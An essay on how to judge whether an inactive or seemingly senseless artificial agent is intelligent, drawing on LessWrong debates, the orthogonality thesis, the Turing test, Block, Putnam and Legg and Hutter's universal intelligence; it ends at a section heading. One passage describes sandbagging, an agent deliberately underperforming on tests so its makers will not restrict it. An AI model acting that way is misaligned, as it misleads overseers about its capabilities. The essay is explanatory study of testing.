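# How to Test Whether an Artificial Agent Is Intelligent When Its Behaviour Looks Senseless

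## The question: how would we recognise a capable agent that does nothing?

To test a machine's intelligence, a tester sets a task, records what the machine does, and infers its ability from the record. This works well as long as the machine does roughly what the tester hoped for. But a program that ignores a puzzle may be unable to solve it, or may be pursuing a goal to which the puzzle is irrelevant, and its score is the same in both cases. Researchers have proposed several criteria for machine intelligence, including likeness to human beings, reward earned across many environments (the basis of a formal measure called universal intelligence) and the gain of resources. An inactive agent is hard to judge by any of these.

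The problem came up in 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, in the comments under Stuart Armstrong's post *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*. Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked readers for their strongest arguments on either side because he wanted a good answer to people who assume that a smart enough machine would work out the right thing to do. One commenter objected that the motivation to act "maximally intelligently and correctly" comes with being a rational agent. Someone replied that an agent might obey that motivation by converting the observable universe into a computer. Another reply was that a very intelligent agent could act "as though it is completely nuts", in which case intelligence tests would stop working. The writer of that reply thought this was "a bit of a side-issue".

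One reply proposed putting the agent in a variety of environments and seeing whether they come to look similar after a while. If a machine leaves a forest, a warehouse and a city all full of paperclips, an observer can infer its goal from the results and credit it with the skill to get there. Knowing the goal beforehand makes the check easier but isn't necessary, because the proposal counts an agent as intelligent if it optimises some utility function in many environments. The exchange ends with an exception. If someone tells a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, to sit still and do nothing, it becomes "a meditating superintelligence", and nobody can easily establish that it is one until it has stopped meditating.

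An agent that seems mad still changes its surroundings, and a patient observer may find a pattern in those changes, but an agent that does nothing leaves no changes to study. The meditating superintelligence has carried out its instruction perfectly, but this isn't evidence of intelligence, because a stone would have carried it out just as well.

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter imagined a superintelligent machine with something like obsessive-compulsive disorder, which might do badly on intelligence tests because of its compulsion. The commenter added that one could argue such a machine is not really intelligent, since it uses its intelligence against itself. That argument infers what the machine is able to do from what it does, and a few definitions help to distinguish the two.

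### What an observer sees of an agent

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it acts on, including the rule that determines which observations and rewards follow from its actions. A chess program's environment includes the board, the opponent and the rules of chess. A reward is a number that the environment sends the agent as a measure of how good its situation is. In a test, the tester decides what earns reward. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Here, saying that an agent "wants" something means only that its utility function ranks that thing above the alternatives, whether or not the agent has feelings about it.

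Rewards and utilities can differ, even in people. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of *The Sims*, a computer game that rewards players for improving a simulated character's status. Many players would rather lock the character in a room without food or a toilet and watch what happens. They would look hopeless by the game's measure of success, even though they are doing exactly what they set out to do.

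A policy is the full rule for what an agent would do after every possible history, where a history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. An observer sees only one history that the policy produced, which leaves most of the policy unknown even in simple cases. Suppose an agent chooses ten times whether to press a button, and between choices sees a lamp that is either on or off. It makes its first choice before any observation, its second after one of two possible observations, its third after one of four possible sequences, and so on. A policy without randomness must therefore specify 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 choices, and a single run reveals ten of them. If the agent left the button alone all ten times, the other 1,013 choices remain open, and 2 to the power of 1,013 different policies fit the record. One of these is the do-nothing policy, which takes the null action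 after every history, but many of the others would have pressed the button if the lamp had behaved differently.

This is why the meditating superintelligence is so hard to identify. Its policy differs from a stone's behaviour only on histories that have not occurred.

The remaining distinction is between capability, what an agent could do if it tried, and performance, what it does in a given test. Armstrong illustrates this in *General purpose intelligence* with a person who has a gun to their head and puts great effort into the minute details of whatever the gunman demands. He notes that the gun has not changed the person's intelligence or ability, only what they do with it. Someone watching the same person an hour earlier would have seen none of that effort.

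### Why intelligence leaves the goal open

The difference between capability and performance matters mainly because some capable agents may not want to do well on tests. The main reason to think some might not is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put into its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His examples include an artificial mind that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating the digits of pi for ever.

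Bostrom draws some support for his thesis from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis can hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire them. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that such a man could still plan flawlessly for his ends.

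The thesis has caveats. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated motivations. An agent may only count as having a goal if the goal helps determine its decisions, which also takes some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about logical possibility, so it does not imply that anyone could easily build an intelligent agent with a goal of their choosing.

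Armstrong writes more bluntly in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He then defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any remaining goal. Anyone who denies this for a particular goal has to hold that no efficient real-world algorithm could have that goal, and that a human society with a million years and vast resources would fail to design such an algorithm.

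The goal of keeping still satisfies these restrictions because it is short to state, easy to check and makes no mention of intelligence. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a strong form of the thesis, on which a goal adds no difficulty to building an intelligent agent beyond the difficulty of computing how to achieve that goal. Few goals are easier to achieve than keeping still. Bostrom's condition about decision-making distinguishes the meditator from the stone. Both keep still, but only the meditator weighs stillness against an alternative. That difference is internal, so a test of behaviour does not detect it.

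How common such agents would be is a separate question. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers on AI risk for moving from the claim that high intelligence can be paired with almost any motivation to the claim that such pairings are likely. Wei Dai, commenting under Armstrong's post, doubted that anyone could yet settle the question, since different ways of building AI constrain its motives differently. A digital copy of a human brain, for instance, would start out with roughly human motives. A more recent essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that such pairings are logically possible but argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour intelligence and open options should tend to win out.

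If that is right, agents with stillness as their final goal would be rare, and a tester could reasonably give them a low prior (the probability assigned before seeing any evidence). The selection argument is much weaker against an agent that keeps still for a time because waiting serves some other goal, perhaps by preserving its options. Because such agents are possible at all, a tester who knows that an agent is intelligent still can't be certain that it wants to pass.

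### From a low score to low ability

The usual reading of a failed test depends on premises that testers rarely write down. Set out in full, it runs as follows.

1. The agent understood the task, including what would count as success.
2. It wanted to succeed, more than it wanted anything that success would have cost it.
3. It believed that effort would pay, so that trying looked better to it than not trying.
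4. A capable agent that meets these conditions scores high.
5. This agent scored low.

It follows that the agent is not capable, at least at this task. A teacher marking an exam reasons the same way, usually safely, because most pupils can read the questions and care about the grade. With an unfamiliar machine, the tester may have no independent reason to think that it understood, wanted or believed any such thing.

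How much a tester can learn from a low score depends on what the tester knows about the machine's goals. In an invented example, the tester starts with a 50 per cent probability that a machine is capable. An incapable machine always scores low. A capable one scores high if it understands the task, wants to succeed and believes that effort pays, and scores low otherwise. If the tester is 90 per cent sure of each condition, and the conditions are independent, all three hold with a probability of 73 per cent, so a capable machine scores low 27 per cent of the time. A low score then usefully lowers the probability that the machine is capable from 50 per cent to 21. If the tester instead knows nothing about the machine's goals and puts only 10 per cent on its wanting to succeed, the same score lowers that probability only from 50 per cent to 48.

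The premises also assume a setting in which the agent can act. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) imagine a server that runs a language model, left in a desert without a power source, and a self-driving car entered in a chess tournament. They write that concluding from these failures that the systems lack general intelligence would risk being as unfair as a dolphin blaming humans for their poor skills in the sea. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and they doubt that anyone can combine all those goals and environments into a single scale without weighting them arbitrarily. Calling an agent capable therefore always means that it is capable at certain tasks in certain environments.

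High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. If an agent solves a hard problem, and we can rule out luck and leaked answers, then it was able to solve it, whatever its goals or reasons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that success on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify conclusions about other kinds. We can draw a definite conclusion about ability from a failure only by making assumptions about the agent's mind, and complete inactivity gives us very little evidence for checking them.

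### Rival explanations of inactivity

When an agent does nothing, there are at least five possible explanations. They differ in whether the agent has any ability and, if it does, in what keeps that ability from showing.

| Explanation | Why nothing happens | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inert object | Nothing in it chooses actions | None; there is no ability to find |
| Incapable agent | It cannot find an action that would help | None that need fail; the low score is accurate |
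| Satisfied agent | It already has what it wants, or stillness is what it wants | It wanted to succeed |
| Agent held back by its beliefs | It expects action to fail, to cost too much or to do harm | It believed that effort would pay |
| Agent withholding effort | It could do the task and prefers not to show it | It wanted to succeed |

Inert objects belong on the list because people too easily credit them with intelligence. Bostrom mentions a customer who remarks that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate, and the readiness of observers to see intelligence in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. Anyone who takes the meditating superintelligence seriously could describe a paving stone as one. A method for finding hidden ability must therefore be able to show when there is none.

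The superintelligence in the 2012 exchange is a satisfied agent if it has adopted the instruction to sit still as its goal. If it wants something else and obeys because it expects to be punished for moving, it behaves the same way but is held back by its beliefs. A capable agent that has misunderstood the task also fits best among agents held back by their beliefs, although in its case the premise about understanding fails too.

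An agent that withholds effort is easy to confuse with a satisfied one, since both could act and do not. But a satisfied agent is indifferent to the test, while one that withholds effort pays close attention to it because it wants a low score. It may expect, for example, that a high score would lead its makers to restrict it. AI researchers use the term "sandbagging" for deliberately performing below one's capability in a test. Sandbagging makes the tester's job harder because the agent can respond to improvements in the test by changing how it fails.

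## Judging intelligence by human likeness and by mistakes

The best-known way of judging a machine by its behaviour is to compare it with a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) judged the question "Can machines think?" too vague and replaced it with the imitation game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In what most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine and has to tell them apart.

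Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Later testers turned this prediction into a pass mark. A machine passes if judges fail to identify it in at least 30 per cent of its conversations.

Turing offered the imitation game as a sufficient but not necessary test of thinking. He called it a very strong objection that a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a man. He answered only that the objection need not trouble us if a machine does play well. A man pretending to be a machine would also lose, because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, but nobody would conclude that he can't think.

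A game that rewards human likeness also rewards human faults. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds receives the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine that gave the right answer at once would reveal that it was a machine, so one that is good at arithmetic must hide its skill to win.

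In another exchange the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and the respondent answers, "Count me out on this one." A player may therefore refuse a task, but the refusal is itself a reply, and under Turing's rules the player "must answer". Turing also assumed that a machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, and he declined to look into other strategies, which would include saying nothing.

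### The contestant that does not answer

*Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) collects transcripts of Turing tests in which the machine was silent or nearly so. The tests took place at the University of Reading in 2008 and the Royal Society in 2014. Each judge conversed with two hidden parties at once, knew that one was a human and the other a machine, and could mark each as human or machine or say they were unsure.

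Technical faults silenced two programs, Cleverbot and Brother Jerome, which were also the weakest conversationalists at their events. At the Royal Society, one judge sent Cleverbot six messages, including "silence is golden" and "shhh", and received only blanks. The judge marked it "unsure", but had correctly marked the other party as human and so could have worked out by elimination that Cleverbot was the machine. At Reading, four of the twelve judges who met Brother Jerome were unsure about it. One of them, a teenager, asked it about Mozart and then whether it was having computer trouble. Another complained of not getting enough information. A third, the most accurate judge of the whole series, correctly noted that the test had failed for technical reasons.

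Warwick and Shah count an unsure verdict in the machine's favour, because the judge has not identified the machine as a machine. Four of the twelve verdicts on Brother Jerome were unsure. That is 33 per cent, which is above the pass mark, so Brother Jerome passed, although Warwick and Shah thought it would be churlish to say so. A tester could even remove the computer and still get a pass. Warwick and Shah call this a serious flaw in the Turing test, since anyone who accepted such a pass as a sign of thought would have to agree that stones think.

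The flaw lies more in the scoring than in the judges, whose verdicts were mostly sensible. A broken machine, an offended human and an intelligent machine that declines to talk all produce the same blank lines, so the blanks alone give a judge little reason to favour any of them. Warwick and Shah's rule counts this lack of evidence in the machine's favour. Turing's interrogator had no "unsure" option and had to name one player as the man and the other as the woman. If a judge has to choose, and the other party chats fluently, the silent one will usually look like the machine. An intelligent machine that declined to talk would then fail along with a broken one, whereas both could pass under Warwick and Shah's rule.

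Warwick and Shah consider voiding any conversation in which a party stays silent for more than 15 or 20 seconds. They reject the idea because the limit would have to apply to the humans too, Turing set no time for replies, and a machine could evade the limit by typing letters and deleting them. They add that it is unscientific to throw out results one doesn't like. This last point is weaker, since an experimenter who discards a run because a cable was broken has done nothing wrong. But the experimenter may be unable to tell whether a silence was caused by a broken cable or by a decision not to speak.

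Silence can look deliberate when it follows sensible replies. Warwick and Shah imagine a judge who asks a hidden party's age five times. The party calls the question rude, then says that its age is irrelevant, and then stops answering. The first two replies showed that the party could follow the conversation, so its silence seems deliberate. An agent that is silent from the start has not shown that it can follow the conversation.

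### Intelligence in the eye of the judge

Another response to these difficulties is that the Turing test was always about the judge. Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. He compares the judge of a Turing test to the judge of a televised cooking contest, whose verdict depends partly on personal taste, so a losing chef is not necessarily a bad one. He also quotes Turing's 1948 remark that we are hardly tempted to imagine intelligence in a thing if "there seems to be little underlying plan" in its behaviour.

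That remark describes well how people would react to an inactive agent. As an account of intelligence, however, it implies that a meditating superintelligence would become intelligent only when it started to act, even though its abilities had not changed. Rapaport is mainly concerned with how people treat systems that talk to them, where the judge's reaction does matter. A tester who wants to know what a silent machine could do needs facts about the machine rather than about the judge's reaction to it.

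Judges also differ in how they react. Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who converse in a friendly way and accept what they hear, from incredulous ones, who probe for weaknesses and have views about what intelligence requires. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have convinced the general public but not, in his view, incredulous judges as a group. He cites a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen as showing that such a system has passed the Turing test. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) cites an earlier public online test, which the same two researchers reported in 2023, as evidence against claims that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had passed.

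Passing the Turing test has so far persuaded few experts that a machine is intelligent. Pantsar's main example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that deceived 33 per cent of its judges in 2014 by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with a pet guinea pig. The persona made odd answers easier to excuse, and researchers were mostly unimpressed. Pantsar blames the test's reliance on deception, which can produce both false positives and false negatives. Many birds deceive predators by acting injured, which biologists generally regard as instinct. An intelligent machine, meanwhile, may be bad at impersonating people, especially as developers usually want users to know they are dealing with a computer.

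Pantsar would instead place the machine in an existing community, such as a group of mathematicians, without telling the members. After enough interactions, a tester would ask them whether they had recognised any member as a computer. This would be fairer to a machine that contributes good mathematics but was not built to deceive. It would help little in testing a machine that contributes nothing, because the members would have no interactions to judge.

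### Good conduct without intelligence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even knowing an agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, would not be enough to tell whether it is intelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He granted for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" without circularity.

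Block's machine relies on there being only finitely many strings of sentences that people can type in an hour. A very large and clever team lists every string that forms a conversation in which at least one party makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

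1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because it only searches a list, and any wit in its answers is the programmers'.

So intelligence is not that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Critics of the second premise can object to the size of the list. Block assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, so his machine only has to be logically possible. Critics can also object that the machine can pass only tests up to a fixed length. Block answers that people have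 the same limit, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

Block argues that if a machine has general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, much as a child's is its own whatever its parents contributed. This answers a possible objection to the third premise, that the intelligence of any programmed machine belongs to its programmers. Block also denies that he has merely redefined "intelligence". He describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Once we learn the trick, we stop crediting the man with brilliant chess, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already depends partly on how behaviour is produced.

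The best reply to Block came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that an intelligent system must also respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This condition seems to exclude the list. But it concerns what happens inside the system, so, as Block points out, anyone who adopts it concedes his main conclusion.

Block's machine matters less in practice than in theory, because nobody will ever encounter a complete list of hour-long conversations. A long, varied conversation that makes sense throughout is therefore still good evidence that a system does more than look up answers. Leaked test questions are a more realistic danger, because a list of answers to one exam is easy to store. A system that never responds needs no stored answers at all, so its silence is very poor evidence that anything is happening inside it.

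### Pain that never shows

Block's machine has the right behaviour but no mind, whereas an older thought experiment in Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965) describes minds without the right behaviour. Putnam was attacking logical behaviourism, the doctrine that all talk about mental events is really talk about actual or possible behaviour. By then, most of its defenders had retreated to the weaker claim that the meanings of mental words guarantee some link with behaviour, which Putnam also rejected.

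Putnam compares pain to a disease. When doctors discovered that a virus causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. They could say this because "polio" had always meant whatever normally causes the symptoms, and a cause can exist without its usual effects. Putnam thinks that pain is the normal cause of wincing and groaning. If so, we can describe people who have pain and never show it without contradicting ourselves.

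Putnam's super-spartans feel pain and dislike it, but for ideological reasons they have trained themselves not to wince, scream or sweat, and they mention their pain only in a pleasant, even voice. A behaviourist could reply that we are entitled to say the community feels pain because its children still cry. Putnam therefore supposes that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and sharing the ideology. He then imagines that one adult gives up the ideology, begins to wince, and reports that the pains are no worse than before. He argues that it would be absurd if our right to say that the whole community feels pain depended on whether this one adult had ever lived.

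Putnam then removes the calm reports of pain, which are all that is left. An essay with the same title, *brains and behavior* (2002), summarises this last step, in which the "X-worlders" neither show pain nor talk about it. Without independent evidence, no one could tell them apart from people who feel no pain, so Putnam imagines that scientists discover waves coming from the brain and learn to decode them.

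Block accepts that the argument carries over to intelligence in one direction, by showing that acting intelligently is not necessary for being intelligent. An intelligent machine might have no tendency to act intelligently because, for example, its programmers made it believe that doing so was against its interests. It is much harder to imagine an unintelligent machine that feigns intelligence perfectly, since doing so would seem to require intelligence. Block therefore needed a separate argument for the other direction, which uses a machine that has no mental states at all.

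Pain and intelligence also differ in a way that limits Putnam's argument. We can imagine a person who is in pain and permanently unable to do anything about it, but it is hard to see what an agent's intelligence would consist in if it could not solve any problem under any conditions. Block distinguishes a disposition, which is what an agent does given an input, from a capacity, which also depends on the agent's internal state. An agent has the disposition to answer if it would answer whenever asked, and the capacity if it would answer when asked, provided it wanted to. A meditating superintelligence has the capacity but not the disposition, whereas a stone has neither.

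Putnam's example therefore refutes the claim that an intelligent agent must tend to act intelligently, but not the claim that it must be able to. A tester has to get evidence from how the agent behaves after its internal state changes, as with Putnam's convert, or from examining its internals, as with his brain waves. For a machine, the closest equivalent of the convert would be a copy of the silent system with the same abilities but a different goal.

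### No domains of stupidity

Armstrong proposed a criterion that does not require a machine to resemble a person. In *General intelligence test*, another LessWrong post, he defines a general intelligence as one that does not perform "stupidly" in a novel environment. He was responding to the worry that developers could optimise a machine specifically for the Turing test. He therefore suggests that examiners test the machine outside its area of competence, keep the task secret beforehand, and change the rules or even cheat, so that it cannot rely on a prepared list of answers.

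Armstrong chose this negative definition because he thought that no agent could do well everywhere. He cited the "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results that, in their usual form, show that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Suppose, for example, that an agent has to predict a sequence of ten zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and all 1,024 possible sequences count equally. Whatever digits the agent has seen so far, half of the sequences that begin with them continue with a zero and half with a one, so every method of prediction gets five digits right on average. An agent that looks for patterns therefore does no better than one that always says zero, or than one that does nothing, if the tester records a blank as a zero.

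The theorems matter less if some environments are more likely than others. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that the theorems are often misinterpreted, and that for many important kinds of problem there are good reasons to rule out the perverse environments they depend on. Another imagined a world where anything that has happened before is less likely to happen again, and asked whether people would act stupidly there. Someone replied that people would notice the pattern and adapt. Any test that ranks agents has to give some environments more weight than others, and universal intelligence gives more weight to simple ones.

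Several commenters objected to the word "stupidly". One suggested that it means failing to achieve a substantial part of one's explicit goals, but the tester then has to know what those goals are. A tester who assumes that an inactive agent's goal is to solve the puzzle will judge its inaction stupid in every environment, while one who allows that its goal may be only to keep still can never call it stupid, and would have to pass a stone in every domain too.

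Armstrong's defence of surprise tests is sound for agents that try to pass them. In the same discussion, he admitted that his criteria were unfair to AI and that he could not think of a method that would reliably both recognise intelligent systems and reject unintelligent ones.

### What an odd mistake proves

Even when the goal is clear, a mistake may be weaker evidence of low intelligence than it seems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish "familiar" intelligence, which works and behaves like ours, from "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. They expect AI to be strange because its construction and history are so unlike ours. They therefore think a bizarre failure on one or a few tasks does not prove that a system lacks high general intelligence.

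Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-labelling program gets it wrong. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such programs had not learned the true concepts and had built a "Potemkin village" that was convincing only on ordinary pictures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer Andrew Ilyas and colleagues' interpretation, based on 2019 experiments showing that the programs respond consistently to image features that people can't see. They add that nobody treats optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

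The strongest objection is that a mistake can reveal the method behind the successes. Goodfellow's argument works like Block's chess example, in which we think less of the games a man has already played once we see how he produces his moves. The argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence on which one blunder lowers the score. If a system answers a question correctly but fails when someone rewords it, the failure suggests that the earlier success came from matching the words. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues only partly answer this objection. They show that an image program has learned something real about pictures, but not that it has learned what a strawberry is in any sense that would help with other tasks. The more widespread a system's failures are, the more they also count against its general intelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it.

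How much a failure counts also depends on how the tester found it. Suppose a broadly capable but strange system fails 5 per cent of easy tasks and a narrow system fails 50 per cent. The narrow system is ten times as likely to fail an easy task picked at random, so even one such failure is strong evidence that the system being tested is the narrow one. But if a critic tries two hundred tasks and publishes one failure, the example tells us nearly nothing, because both systems are almost certain to fail at least one task if failures on different tasks are independent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about the mistakes that critics go looking for, including those on adversarial images, but their argument is weaker for mistakes that turn up in a fair sample.

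Their argument also helps little with an agent that does nothing. We can excuse a system that confuses a strawberry with a poodle because it labels so many other pictures correctly, but an agent that does nothing has no successes to set against its failures.

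## Scoring reward across all environments

A tester who relies on human judges or hand-picked tasks builds personal taste into the result. To avoid this, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a formula that scores an agent by the reward it would earn in every environment a computer could simulate. They condensed some seventy informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one, which takes intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula, universal intelligence, expresses this definition mathematically. Theorists still use the formula, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as a quantitative definition of machine intelligence whose main obstacle is that nobody can compute it.

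### Why the measure uses reward

The definition mentions goals, so the tester needs a way to give the agent one. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal in, but the agent would then have only that goal. Explaining the goal in words works with people but fails even with dogs and cats. They therefore used rewards, as animal trainers do, and made the agent's goal to collect as much reward as possible. A tester can then switch the same agent from chess to mazes by changing only what earns reward.

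One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps the dollar if it is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess, without having to be told the rules.

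Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that earns no reward under this method may have failed either to solve the task or to discover what the task was. Animal researchers have the same trouble interpreting their results. Legg and Hutter also write that the agent's goal is to maximise reward, but their formula does not test this assumption. It scores any policy, including that of an agent with no interest in the reward signal.

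### Expected reward and luck

The first part of the formula is the value V(π, μ) of a policy π in an environment μ. This is the total reward the policy earns in that environment, averaged because both the agent and the environment may involve chance.

A total needs a time limit or some other way of comparing early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and from then on earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the explorer 36. They draw level at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle, but any such factor limits how far ahead it pays to plan. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1:

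V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

Here r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. How quickly the rewards run out now depends on the environment, so the tester does not have to choose a time preference.

Another of their examples shows that averaging within one environment does not remove all luck. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or No?" The questioner hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. An intelligent player may experiment a little, but will have settled on yes by the thirteenth note. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no to that note and survive.

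Legg and Hutter hold that yes was still the intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. In this game the gun is certain, so the sensible player does worse, and the value of the policy here doesn't reflect the intelligence of the answer. Only an average over many games can show that the sensible player chose well, because in most of those games a pattern that has held twelve times holds again. A player who refuses to answer also survives, and an observer who saw only this game couldn't tell whether that player was dim, lucky or suspicious.

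### The weight of an environment

There are infinitely many environments, so the formula cannot give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, and give more weight to the simpler ones. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth.

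To measure simplicity they use description complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them, while a long irregular string has no program much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2^−K(μ). An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum:

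Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

To score a policy, we work out the total reward it would earn on average in each admissible environment, multiply that by the environment's weight, and add up the results. Legg and Hutter point out that the "no free lunch" theorems do not apply because the weights are unequal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and K can only be approximated.

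The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it fails to exploit even obvious regularities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among countless others and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations does better than either. Programs that remember more or plan further ahead do better still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its history so far, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

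Doing nothing can be a mistake or the best policy, depending on the environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a tiny reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down and receives sixteen times the reward that resting would give in the same cycle. An agent that looks only one step ahead rests at the bottom and misses most of the available reward. In another example, the environment is extremely complicated but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is optimal.

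### An agent with no wish to act

Legg and Hutter themselves raise the problem of the inactive agent before they introduce reward. They allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" but have no objective, or might not want to use its intelligence on its surroundings. In either case, they write, its intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". They therefore consider only agents that actively pursue a goal.

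Whether such intelligence is unobservable depends partly on how firmly the agent is committed to inaction. Universal intelligence is a measure of the agent's whole policy, most of which a particular tester never sees. Suppose an agent keeps still until it sees a certain string of a hundred zeros and ones, then maximises reward. It earns credit in the environments that display that string. But if the string is irregular, an environment designed to display it needs a program of roughly a hundred bits, so its weight in the sum is tiny. A few simpler environments would eventually display the string by running through all possible strings, but in most simple environments the agent would never move. It would therefore score well below an agent with the same abilities and no such condition. An agent that keeps still under all conditions gets no credit for ability in any environment.

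The claim about practical consequence is harder to defend, because an intelligent machine without a motive has no consequences only until it gains one, and people may be able to give it one. Suppose two machines are silent because one is broken and the other, which could design vaccines, has no motive to do so. An owner who knew which was which could give the second machine a new goal, and would lose a great deal by scrapping it. An owner who wrongly believed both were broken might connect the second to equipment that gave it a reason to act.

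Legg and Hutter could answer that they were defining something else. They say that they aim to build powerful and flexible machines, and a machine that never acts is no use for that. Similarly, they say of Block's machine that if an agent performs well across a wide range of environments, they do not care whether it reasons or looks up answers. This position is consistent, but it sets aside the problem of the inactive agent without solving it. An engineer who wants to compare working systems can accept that. But someone who has to decide whether a silent machine is harmless can't treat low universal intelligence as evidence of low capability, because Legg and Hutter excluded from the start those agents that are capable but score low.

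Definitions that avoid reward are not automatically better. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. An inactive agent could have this capacity, but a tester would still have to see it adapt to something to confirm that it does.

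### Three environments and a button

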